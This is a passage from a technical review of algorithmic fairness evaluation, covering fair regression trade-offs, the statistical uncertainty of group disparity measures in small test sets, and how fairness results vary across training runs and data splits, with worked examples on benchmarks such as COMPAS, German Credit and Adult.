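The limit is not very informative when outcomes are hard to predict. For Communities and Crime, it implies that the groups' MSEs must add up to at least 0.024. In the experiments described below, a random forest with no fairness constraint had an overall MSE of 0.020, which implies a sum of about 0.04, so the limit alone wouldn't show that parity increases error. Zhao also derives a version for noisy outcomes, but it subtracts twice the groups' unavoidable errors and can easily become uninformative.

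Zhao also points out that parity appears to reduce accuracy more when the unconstrained model uses the sensitive attribute. The attribute makes that model more accurate, but it doesn't help once the predictions have to be independent of it.

### The early comparisons

Berk and colleagues compared datasets using what they call the price of fairness. They fix the share α of the unconstrained model's fairness penalty that may remain, and calculate

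price of fairness = lowest MSE with that penalty or less / MSE of the unconstrained model.

A price of 1.1 at α = 0.2 means that removing 80% of the penalty raises the MSE by 10%. The group penalty is a squared gap, so α = 0.25 corresponds to halving the gap.

Berk and colleagues used six datasets and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Only two datasets have numeric outcomes: Communities and Crime, and a set of 5,969 prison inmates for whom the model predicts sentence length. For Adult, COMPAS, Law School and a credit card dataset, they treated the probabilities from a logistic regression as the predictions. They describe the loss of accuracy as mild for COMPAS and the prison sentences but steadily rising for Communities and Crime and for Law School. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness depends heavily on the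 dataset, and they found few general rules.

These prices of fairness are hard to compare for two reasons. The smaller group had 227 communities in one numeric dataset and 385 inmates in the other, or about 23 and 39 per test fold, and the researchers do not report how much the curves vary across folds. The price also depends on how predictable the outcome is. Adding 4 to an MSE of 16 gives a price of 1.25, while adding 4 to an MSE of 4 gives a price of 2, even though the predictions have moved equally far.

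Agarwal and colleagues turn regression into a set of classification problems, one for each cutoff on a grid, and limit the disparity at every cutoff. Their method works with any type of model that can handle weighted classification, and they tested it with linear models and tree ensembles on several standard datasets.

The most useful numbers for this method come from Chzhen and colleagues, who compared it with their own method. They used 30 random splits of five datasets, with 70% of the records for training. The table shows the random forest results as MSE / KS distance, with the standard deviation across splits after each ±.

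| Dataset | Unconstrained | Agarwal's method | Barycenter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.020 ± 0.002 / 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.029 ± 0.003 / 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.033 ± 0.003 / 0.08 ± 0.01 |
| Law School (grades) | 0.046 ± 0.005 / 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.050 ± 0.005 / 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.064 ± 0.006 / 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| US youth survey (grades) | 0.055 ± 0.006 / 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.065 ± 0.006 / 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.070 ± 0.007 / 0.03 ± 0.01 |
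| Portuguese students (grades) | 3.59 ± 0.39 / 0.45 ± 0.05 | 3.87 ± 0.41 / 0.07 ± 0.01 | 4.18 ± 0.38 / 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| University students (grades) | 1.31 ± 0.13 / 0.10 ± 0.01 | 1.40 ± 0.13 / 0.02 ± 0.01 | 1.49 ± 0.14 / 0.01 ± 0.01 |

The barycenter method raised the MSE by 14% to 65%, a much larger relative change than the point or two of accuracy that fairness methods often lose in classification. But the units differ, and these methods removed nearly all of the disparity, including the part whose removal increases error the most. Agarwal's method had a lower MSE but left more disparity on every dataset, so the table doesn't show which method is better. Cruz and Hardt criticised the same kind of mismatch in comparisons of classifiers.

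On Communities and Crime, the barycenter method added 0.013 to the MSE, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.012. On Law School it added 0.018, which is harder to explain because the unconstrained KS distance was only 0.11. If both groups' predictions were bell-shaped with the same spread, closing such a small gap should add less than 0.005, even with the widest possible spread of predictions. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from estimation error or model tuning rather than from parity itself.

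Zhao's experiment on Law School gave a similar result. Zhao trained a neural network with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal features and repeated each setting five times. At a moderate penalty, the KS distance fell from 0.30 to 0.12 and the error fell slightly, from 0.034 to 0.030. Zhao suspects that the method's limits on the network's weights reduced overfitting. At the strongest penalty, the error was 0.035 and the KS distance was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.06. With that much variation, five runs are too few to show how close to parity the method usually gets.

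Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, changed ordinary linear regression as little as possible. They used a ridge penalty, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero, to control the effect of the sensitive attributes. They chose the penalty's strength to give the required level of fairness, then estimated the rest of the model. On six datasets, their method predicted better than two more complicated methods at the same level of fairness. One of these, by Komiyama and colleagues (2018), limits how much of the variation in predictions the sensitive attributes explain. Scutari and colleagues also found a source of bias in the original evaluation of that method.

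### Comparisons from 2026

Wang, Zhang and Wong tested whether the first reductions in disparity sacrifice as little accuracy in practice as in theory. They simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 records with two equal groups. Removing almost half the gap on the test records sacrificed about a quarter as much accuracy as removing all of it, as in the worked example. A single simulation with three groups gave the same fraction. In that simulation, predictions for the smallest group, a fifth of the population, had to move almost three times as far as those for the largest.

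They also predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 Californian adults in census data, using a single split. Removing more than 90% of the gap between white and non-white adults lowered R² (the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains) by only 0.008, from 0.582. Halving the gap caused 39% of that loss, more than the expected quarter, partly because the method slightly alters predictions when it converts them to ranks and back. When white, Black and Asian adults were treated as separate groups, the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults, which comparing each group only with white adults would have missed.

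Petrulionyte and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 21 datasets and 11 seeds. Their disparity measure is the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute, which also works when the attribute is a set of continuous numbers. They compared four existing types of method with two new ways of training a neural network to reduce this variance. At each of three limits on disparity, one of the new methods most often had the lowest MSE.

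These results are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair in real applications. The sensitive attributes were ordinary numeric columns that the researchers picked because they helped to predict the outcome. The researchers also kept only the 21 of 105 datasets on which they expected fairness to reduce accuracy noticeably. That makes sense for a stress test of methods, but it rules out any conclusion about how often a trade-off occurs. Counting wins also doesn't measure how large the differences were.

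The second experiment used real demographic data from the Communities and Crime dataset, with ten continuous attributes such as ethnic and age composition. Over five splits of the data, a simple linear method that trained in under a second did about as well as the two new methods across most of the range. At one setting, one of the new methods beat a more established competitor in all five splits, but the researchers don't treat this as statistically significant.

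Other recent work relies on the same few datasets. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) evaluates a method that doesn't need the sensitive attribute at prediction time, and the real datasets it uses are again Communities and Crime and Law School. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the barycenter idea to other kinds of error, such as those used for predicting counts. Its theory assumes that the model is trained on one set of records and the predictions are adjusted using another, but its experiments use the same records for both to avoid wasting data.

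There is much less evidence on fair regression than on fair classification. Regression has no counterpart to FairGround or to the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Nearly all the experiments above come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few competitors. Even papers that use the same dataset aren't always comparable. Berk and Chzhen divided the communities in Communities and Crime differently, so the smaller group had 227 communities in Berk's version and 970 in Chzhen's.

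### Distances in a small test set

The KS and Wasserstein distances are almost never zero in a finite test set, even when the model treats the groups identically. The KS distance picks out the largest gap at any cutoff, so it also picks up the largest chance fluctuation. If the two groups' predictions have the same continuous distribution, its expected value is about

0.87 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of test records in the groups. The table gives the average distance that would appear by chance alone. The last two columns assume bell-shaped predictions and are in standard deviations of the predictions.

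| Test records per group | KS distance | Wasserstein distance (W1) | Gap in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In Chzhen's experiment, the Communities and Crime test sets had about 300 communities per group, so chance alone would produce a KS distance of about 0.07 even if the two groups' predictions had the same distribution. The barycenter method's distance of 0.08 is therefore about as close to parity as the test could detect.

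The KS distances reported for the Portuguese students are implausibly low. The dataset has 649 students, so each test set had about 195, and chance alone should produce an average distance of about 0.12. The table reports 0.02 for the barycenter method and 0.07 for Agarwal's. Predictions with few distinct values would lower the distance. The barycenter adjustment may also have used the test students' own features, which it could do without knowing their outcomes. Either way, the 0.02 is poor evidence of how fair the model would be for new students.

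The adjustment also relies on estimates of each group's distribution from a finite sample. In the census experiment, some disparity remained on the test records even when Wang, Zhang and Wong required exact parity on the records used for the adjustment. Less than 10% of the gap remained with two groups, but with three, the largest gap only fell from 0.28 to 0.08. Chzhen and colleagues prove that their method's expected KS distance in the whole population is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of unlabelled records in the smaller group. The bound is conservative, but guaranteeing an expected distance of at most 0.1 would take about 3,600 records in that group, more than five times the entire Portuguese dataset.

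## How precisely a small test set measures disparity

Gaps between classification rates also vary by chance, even for a single finished model, because each test set contains different people. (Retraining the model adds more variation, which the next section covers.)

### The standard error of a gap

Each person in a group either gets the positive prediction or doesn't. If a share *p* of the group's whole population would get it, a single prediction, coded as 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). The rate among *n* randomly sampled people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two groups contain different people, so their sampling errors are independent and the variances add up. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error in the gap, is therefore

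SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

In large samples, the estimated gap falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap 95% of the time, so the normal 95% confidence interval is the estimated gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

A test set of 300 records from German Credit contains, on average, 93 people coded as women and 207 coded as men. Suppose a classifier approves 75% of the women and 80% of the men. The gap is 0.05, and its standard error is √(0.1875/93 + 0.16/207) = 0.053. The 95% interval is 0.05 ± 0.10, or from −0.05 to 0.15. The true gap could slightly favour women or favour men by well over 0.1, the limit for an acceptable gap in many papers.

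The women account for 72% of the variance because there are fewer of them. Even with an unlimited number of men, the interval would shrink only to about 0.09 either way. Halving the original interval would take four times as many test records, or 1,200, which is more than the whole dataset contains.

True positive rates are even less precise, because they use only people with a positive outcome. The table uses the same rates, 0.75 and 0.80, for each measure.

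| Measure | Women who count | Men who count | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted good | 93 | 207 | 0.10 |
| True positive rate | 60 | 150 | 0.13 |
| False positive rate | 33 | 57 | 0.18 |

The standard error is also smaller when the rates are close to 0 or 1. The logistic regression in the first section had a demographic parity difference of 0.072, with an interval of about 0.08 either way, so that gap could be chance. Its equal opportunity difference was 0.130, with an interval of only 0.07 either way, but the women's rate was 58 out of 59, and the normal formula is unreliable for rates so close to 1.

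### Gaps that appear by chance

Most studies report the size of a gap and ignore its direction, which makes small gaps look larger than they are. If a model treats women and men identically, the measured gap will favour women in some test sets and men in others, and the signed gaps will average out to zero. Their absolute values can't cancel, so they average about 0.8 standard errors.

In the German Credit example, a model that approved 78.5% of both groups in the population would have an average measured gap of about 0.04. The gap would exceed 0.05 in about a third of test sets and 0.10 in about one in twenty. This upward bias is largest for the fairest models and shrinks as the true gap grows. With a true gap of 0.05, the average measured gap is about 0.06, and with a true gap of 0.10 there is almost no bias.

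The equalized odds difference has a larger bias because it is the larger of two noisy gaps. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 0.75 in both groups, close to the overall rates of the logistic regression in the first section. Its true equalized odds difference is zero, but the value measured on a German Credit test set would average about 0.08.

The problem gets worse with more groups. When there are more than two, researchers often report the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which picks out the groups with the most extreme sampling errors. The table shows the average gap that would appear by chance if every group had a true rate of 0.8 and the same number of test records.

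| Number of groups | 300 test records | 5,000 test records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that both the average and the largest distance of the groups' rates from their mean are biased upward. Their simulations show the same for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. When they divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, the bias grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem less fair by language than by age just because the data have more language groups than age groups.

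### Rates that jump when one person is added

In a group of *n* people, a selection rate can take only *n* + 1 values, so adding one person can change the rate abruptly. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that as a small sample grows, the distributions of accuracy, the true positive rate and other common measures change in irregular jumps rather than narrowing smoothly.

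One example uses US census data, where a model predicted a high income for 23% of multiracial people. Suppose an auditor checks whether a group's rate is 20% or lower. In a sample of nine people, that means at most one positive prediction, which happens 35% of the time when the true rate is 23%. A sample of ten allows two positive predictions, and the probability rises to 59%. Two groups that a model treats identically can have quite different chances of failing such a check because one has an extra member.

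Some measures may be undefined in a small group, such as the true positive rate when nobody in the group has a positive outcome. With a base rate of 24%, this happens in about a quarter of groups of five. Software that records the missing rate as zero would then report a large gap without evidence for it.

### Eight evaluations of one method

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) shows how much a few people can affect a published result. It tests Fairlearn's version of separate thresholds in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, lending, health care and education. Two evaluations use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources.

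In the COMPAS evaluation, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the largest possible value, before any adjustment. But the test set of 1,235 defendants included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed just these eight people, the difference fell to 0.296.

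The same check reversed several apparent failures of the method. The table shows the demographic parity difference before and after Narla applied the thresholds.

| Dataset and model | All groups | Groups of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
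| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Census income, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

Four of the six models seemed to become less fair when all groups were included, but all six became fairer when the small groups were left out. The COMPAS values of 0.571, 0.714 and 0.857 are four, five and six sevenths, which is what one would expect if the largest gap was between the seven Asian defendants and a group with a rate of 0 or 1. Even the census test set of 20,000 people had this problem, because two of its groups had only 5 and 25 members.

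Across all the evaluations, 14 combinations of model and dataset started with a demographic parity difference above 0.2. The method reduced the difference in nine of them when every group was included, and in 13 when only groups of at least 30 were. If the law school data is counted only once, 11 or 12 combinations remain, depending on which evaluation is kept, and the method reduced the difference in all but one of them.

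The remaining exception was a random forest that predicted the results of Portuguese mathematics students. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the training records, which a random forest overfits severely. Choosing the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the training records made a large difference:

| Random forest | Before thresholds | Thresholds chosen on training records | Thresholds chosen on held-out records |
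|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics students | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| MEPS | 0.089 (0.086 in the held-out run) | 0.253 | 0.037 |

For logistic regression and gradient boosting, however, held-out thresholds gave smaller improvements in all four cases. These models overfit less, and they had fewer records left for training.

The figure of 0.007 is also imprecise. The dataset has 395 students, so a test set of one fifth, the share used for COMPAS, would have about 79. The 95% interval for the gap between girls and boys would extend about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. The result would be compatible with a true gap of zero or 0.15, and even the original gap of 0.235 is only just distinguishable from zero.

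Narla also reports that the method increased the disparity in three of the four combinations where it started below 0.05. One increase, from 0.018 to 0.019, is too small to mean much. The other two came from loans to agricultural businesses. With gradient boosting, the thresholds raised the predicted default rate from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, and the disparity rose from 0.009 to 0.031. A rate of 17% has a standard error about 2.7 times that of a rate of 2%, so the average gap due to chance would have grown by the same factor, and much of the apparent harm may be noise.

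The main results come from a single random seed, 42. Narla found that the method's output varied between otherwise identical runs because it decides some cases at random. Setting the seed made the output repeatable, but doesn't show what another seed would have given. The evidence that tiny groups distorted the COMPAS results is strong, since it follows from the group sizes, but the tally of successes is much less certain.

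### Intervals for small groups

The normal interval fails when a group's rate is close to 0 or 1. For example, if a model refuses both members of a group of two, the estimated variance p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width even though two people are too few to establish the rate exactly.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the Adult dataset. The table gives 95% intervals for the difference between each group's selection rate and everyone else's.

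| Group | Test records | Normal | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

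The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing many new samples from the test records, with replacement, and recalculating the gap each time. It can handle measures that have no simple formula, but it can only reuse the people already in the test set. If the model selected neither girl, no resample will contain a selected girl, so the bootstrap interval is as narrow as the normal interval.

The bootstrap can also fail in larger samples. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation that 95% bootstrap regions contained the true values only about 89% to 93% of the time, even with 2,000 to 8,000 records. The simulation used squared prediction errors instead of classification rates, so the shortfall may differ for the measures here. Their own method calculates how far one would have to reweight the records to produce a given disparity,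 and its coverage was much closer to 95%.

Their COMPAS example has a different problem, an interval that is too narrow. They estimate that precision was 0.018 to 0.058 higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They report 2,174 defendants across the two groups, and with that many the standard formula gives a margin of at least 0.04 either way, which is twice theirs and enough to include zero. Their interval is about what one would get by treating the white defendants' precision as known exactly, but an interval for a gap has to allow for sampling error in both groups.

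A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before seeing the data. A flat prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With a flat prior, a selection rate of nearly 70% is still plausible after two refusals out of two, which is why the interval in the first row is so wide. For groups this small, the result depends largely on the choice of prior. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on the training data, the upper end of that interval fell from 0.488 to between 0.000 and 0.037. For the two largest groups, the prior hardly mattered.

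Exact methods need no prior, and they calculate the probabilities of all possible counts instead of relying on the normal curve. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, explain that "exact" usually means that a 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. An interval that guarantees this for every pair of true rates must be wider than necessary for most pairs.

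Exact tests can also give odd results. In one of their examples, 5 successes out of 9 in one group and 7 out of 7 in the other give a p-value of 0.0496, just below the usual limit of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no true gap.) Adding one person to the second group raises the p-value above 0.05, whether that person is a success or a failure. Some software calculates the p-value and the interval by different methods, so one may indicate a gap when the other doesn't.

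Fay and Hunsberger recommend exact intervals that allow an equal chance of error on each side. When a strict guarantee isn't essential, they suggest mid-p methods, which count only half the probability of the observed result and come closer to 95% coverage on average.

For the 58 out of 59 women and 128 out of 150 men in the first section, the choice of method makes little difference. The normal interval for the gap in true positive rates is 0.06 to 0.20, the Bayesian interval with a flat prior is about 0.04 to 0.19, and Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.003. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

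### Dropping, correcting or smoothing small groups

A minimum group size, such as the 30 records in Narla's check, is the simplest remedy and prevents the worst distortions. But in a group of 30 with a selection rate of one half, the interval for that rate alone still extends about 0.18 either way. For true positive rates, the minimum should count only group members with a positive outcome. Leaving groups out also means that nobody checks how the model treats them, and Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised people. In the full Adult dataset, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one.

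Lum and colleagues propose correcting the bias instead. They measure disparity by the variance of the groups' rates and subtract the part that sampling error would produce:

corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average squared standard error.

In the German Credit example, the observed rates of 0.75 and 0.80 have a variance of 0.00125, and the average squared standard error is 0.00139. Subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number, so the corrected estimate of the variance is zero. The method corrects the variance between groups rather than the gap between their rates, so it can't remove the bias from a reported demographic parity difference.

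A bootstrap interval for this variance needs a second correction, because resampling adds sampling error to data that already contain it. In simulations of 100 groups with the same true rate, intervals with no correction or one correction never contained the true variance of zero. Intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates differed, intervals with both corrections contained the true variance 93% to 95% of the time.

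For a gradient boosting model trained on Adult, the uncorrected intervals suggested that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The method still shares a weakness with the normal interval. When a tiny group has a rate of exactly 0 or 1, its estimated standard error is zero, so the correction subtracts nothing for that group.

Briscoe and colleagues smooth a small group's results by adding the equivalent of 5 to 20 records with the average results of everyone else. To test this, they repeatedly drew small samples from larger groups. In every experiment, the smoothed measures were closer to the full group's values than the unsmoothed ones. They recommend smoothing only when the comparison group has at least 100 records.

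Smoothing may be reasonable for estimating a rate, but it is risky when checking for discrimination because it can hide real disparities. If a group has 10 members, adding 10 average records halves any gap in selection rates, whether or not the gap is real.

### Testing whether a gap is real

A fixed limit, such as 0.1, is the same whether the gap was measured on ten people or ten thousand. Ferrara and colleagues replace it with a test that adapts to the size of the group. They count the selected and unselected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the normal interval, and otherwise the Bayesian one. They report a violation if the interval excludes zero. The German Credit example would need the Bayesian interval even to compare women and men, since the model refused only about 23 women.

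Setting the minimum count at 30 made little difference. Across all groups and 20 splits of the Adult dataset, the test found 1,159 violations with a minimum of 1 and 1,097 with a minimum of 30, and the total barely changed for minimums between 10 and 1,000. In one small COMPAS group, a fixed limit of 0.1 would have reported a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the adaptive test never did.

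But this test can't detect discrimination against a group that is too small. If a model refuses 90% of the population and every member of a group, the test can detect the disadvantage only if the group has at least 35 members. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Tang and colleagues nonetheless issue a "certificate of fairness" when the interval includes zero, so a smaller test set makes a model easier to certify.

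Testing many groups, by contrast, produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about one in twenty groups with no true gap will appear to have one. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) therefore extends its proposed tests to allow for many overlapping groups. Tang and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when they flag individual groups. It sets a stricter standard as the number of groups grows and limits the expected share of false alarms among those flagged.

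*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the interval into a score by measuring how far its nearest end is from zero. In the German Credit example, the selection gap of 0.05 scores zero because its interval includes zero. The true positive gap of 0.130 scores about 0.04, using the Bayesian interval. Scoring this way avoids penalising a model for noise, but the same true gap will tend to score higher on a larger test set, so scores from German Credit and Adult aren't comparable.

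In a very large test set, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore separates evidence that a disparity exists from evidence that it exceeds a chosen tolerance. The whole interval must lie above 0.1 to show that a gap is larger than 0.1, and between −0.1 and 0.1 to show that it is acceptably small. The German Credit interval, from −0.05 to 0.15, meets neither condition.

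## Variation across random splits and training runs

The intervals in the previous section describe one finished model, so they cover only the variation that comes from the choice of test records. When a model is retrained, its results can also vary with the people in the training data and with random choices during training. Experiments differ in which of these three sources they change.

| Design | Test records | Training records | Random choices in training |
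|---|---|---|---|
| One split, many seeds | Fixed | Fixed | Vary |
| One split, bootstrap of the test set | Vary | Fixed | Fixed |
| One split, bootstrap of the training set | Fixed | Vary | Vary if the seed changes |
| Many random splits | Vary | Vary | Usually vary |
| Cross-validation | Vary, each record tested once | Vary | Usually vary |

Friedler's and Chen's comparisons used many splits. The spread across splits mixes the three sources, so it can't show how much each one contributes.

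The sources of variation that matter depend on the question. A bank checking a model it already uses needs to account only for the sampling error of the test set. A researcher recommending a method to other banks needs to account for all three sources, because those banks will train new models on their own records.

### The order of the training records

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) isolated the random choices in training by keeping one split fixed and training a small neural network 50 times in each setting. In their main task, the network predicted high incomes from US census data. The average of the two equalized odds gaps between men and women varied widely from run to run, while the F1 score varied much less. The average gap also varied widely when they trained with reweighting or either of two in-processing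 methods.

A neural network learns from small batches of records over many passes through the training set, called epochs, each in a new random order. When two runs used the same orders but different initial weights, their disparities rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.04 for runs with the same initial weights but different orders, so the order of the data caused most of the variation.

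The last few batches strongly affect the final model, and predictions for poorly represented groups change most often. In the income data, women with high incomes were the smallest of the four combinations of sex and outcome. Their predictions were almost twice as likely to change between epochs as those for any other combination.

Disparity can change between runs even when accuracy hardly does. Suppose high-income women make up 10% of a test set and one run identifies all of them. If a second run misses one in twenty of them but makes the same predictions for everyone else, the true positive rate for women is five percentage points lower, while accuracy is only half a point lower.

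Ganesh and colleagues showed that the effect is strong enough to use deliberately. They trained finished models for one more epoch, with the data ordered so that the last batches had equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. This reduced the disparity about as much as established fairness methods did. A different order increased the disparity without much effect on overall performance.

The training set had about 137,000 records, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order of the records would matter with the 700 training records of German Credit. Order matters less for some models. Ordinary logistic regression has a single best set of weights, and standard software finds it whatever the order.

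A larger test set doesn't remove the variation across training runs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured the share of words it got wrong for each group of speakers. When they enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

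Ordinary validation also did not reveal the problem. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection.

### How often retrained models agree about a person

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, divided a dataset into training and test records and drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training records. They trained one model on each sample, tested every model on the same test records, and repeated this for ten splits. They prefer this method to cross-validation, which usually produces only a few models and can give unstable estimates when the models differ a lot.

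Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models chosen at random agree about a person. If B₁ of the B models give the positive prediction and B₀ give the negative one, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Suppose 82 of the 101 models predict that a defendant will be arrested again and 19 predict the opposite. The self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 19 × 82)/(101 × 100) = 0.691. It would be 1 if all the models agreed and 0.495 if they split 51 to 50. The formula doesn't use the recorded outcome, so self-consistency can be 1 even when every model is wrong.

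On COMPAS, about half of the defendants in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7 with random forests. For each of them, at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter of the defendants had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their predictions were close to a coin toss. The pattern was almost the same for white and non-white defendants. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but the models disagreed more about men than about women.

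These figures depend on the type of model. Logistic regressions on COMPAS had an average self-consistency of 0.88. The bootstrap may inflate the disagreement somewhat, because each sample leaves out about 37% of the training records and repeats some of the others.

### Whether most benchmarks are close to fair

Cooper and colleagues also averaged each group's error rates over all the models. They did this for COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, a dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, three tasks from Californian census data, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. Their version of German Credit had only 690 records because they removed everyone whose sex was unclear from the coding. The Texas mortgage data had 576,978 records.

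They concluded that most of these benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method. Individual models often had larger gaps between groups, but in different directions. Among 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS, one wrongly predicted a new arrest for 20.1% of non-white defendants and 10.1% of white defendants. Another had an error rate of this kind that was 3.8 percentage points higher for white defendants. Averaging across models largely cancels these gaps, so a study that trains only a few models may report a disparity that would not appear in others.

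Cooper and colleagues name Adult as one of two exceptions, and in their appendix they single out Adult and the Californian employment task for gaps between the sexes above three percentage points. But their tables include other gaps of that size. With logistic regression, for example, one error gap was 4.9 points between the sexes for Californian incomes, and another was 4.0 points between ethnic groups for Texas mortgages.

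The published figures also make the gaps look smaller than they would under the usual definitions. The paper defines the false positive rate in the standard way, as a share of people with a negative outcome. In the results, however, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error rate, so they must be shares of the whole group. One can recover the standard rates from the share predicted positive, which the paper also reports. For logistic regression on COMPAS, this gives:

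| | Non-white defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, share of whole group | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2.1 |
| False positives, share of those not rearrested | 29% | 21% | 8 |
| False negatives, share of whole group | 18.3% | 20.7% | 2.4 |
| False negatives, share of those rearrested | 37% | 53% | 16 |

The true positive rates therefore differ by about 16 points even after averaging over 1,010 models, which is too large a gap to count as close to equal opportunity. This does not undermine the evidence that individual models vary a lot, but the claim that the disparity mostly disappears on average is wrong for COMPAS under the standard definitions.

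The finding also doesn't extend to demographic parity. The same logistic regressions predicted a new arrest for 45.3% of non-white defendants and 30.8% of white defendants, a gap of 14.5 points. On Adult, the gap between men and women was 18.3 points. Both gaps are averages over many models, so random variation in training can't explain them.

The average gap may also be much smaller than the gap of the one model that a court or bank would normally use. Cooper and colleagues therefore combine the models into one that makes the majority prediction but abstains when self-consistency is below 0.75. With 101 models, it makes a prediction only if at least 87 agree.

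Letting a combined model abstain improves accuracy partly by leaving out the hard cases. For random forests on COMPAS, the error rate fell from about 37% to 24%, but the combined model abstained for 54% of defendants. The demographic parity difference among the rest also rose from 13.0 to 24.3 points. On Adult, the combined model abstained for 28% of men and 11% of women. Someone else has to decide those cases, and the results don't show how fair those decisions would be.

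A second version abstains less by replacing each of the 101 voters with the majority vote of a smaller group of models. On COMPAS, it abstained for about 11% of defendants, and the error rate was about 32% for non-white defendants and 30% for white defendants.

Abstention can make a model look better than it is, as happened with the German Credit dataset. With decision trees, the first version abstained for 65% of borrowers and predicted "good" for at least 97% of the others. Its error gaps were below one point, as expected when a model predicts "good" for nearly everyone it classifies. When Cooper and colleagues ran 1,000 splits of this dataset, the error rate for women still had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. They conclude that the dataset is too small to support reliable generalisations.

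### Repeated splits reuse the same people

Fifty splits of German Credit, with 300 test records each, give 15,000 test predictions but involve only 1,000 borrowers. Each borrower appears in about 15 of the test sets. Two splits share, on average, 90 of their 300 test borrowers and 490 of their 700 training borrowers. If the women in the dataset happen to be unusual, they affect all fifty results, and adding more splits can't average out that effect.

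An ordinary paired t test does not account for the overlap between splits. It divides the mean of the paired differences from J splits by S/√J, where S is the standard deviation of those differences. This treats every split as a new dataset, so the apparent precision keeps improving as researchers add splits.

Suppose instead that the results of any two splits have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean is then

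σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J),

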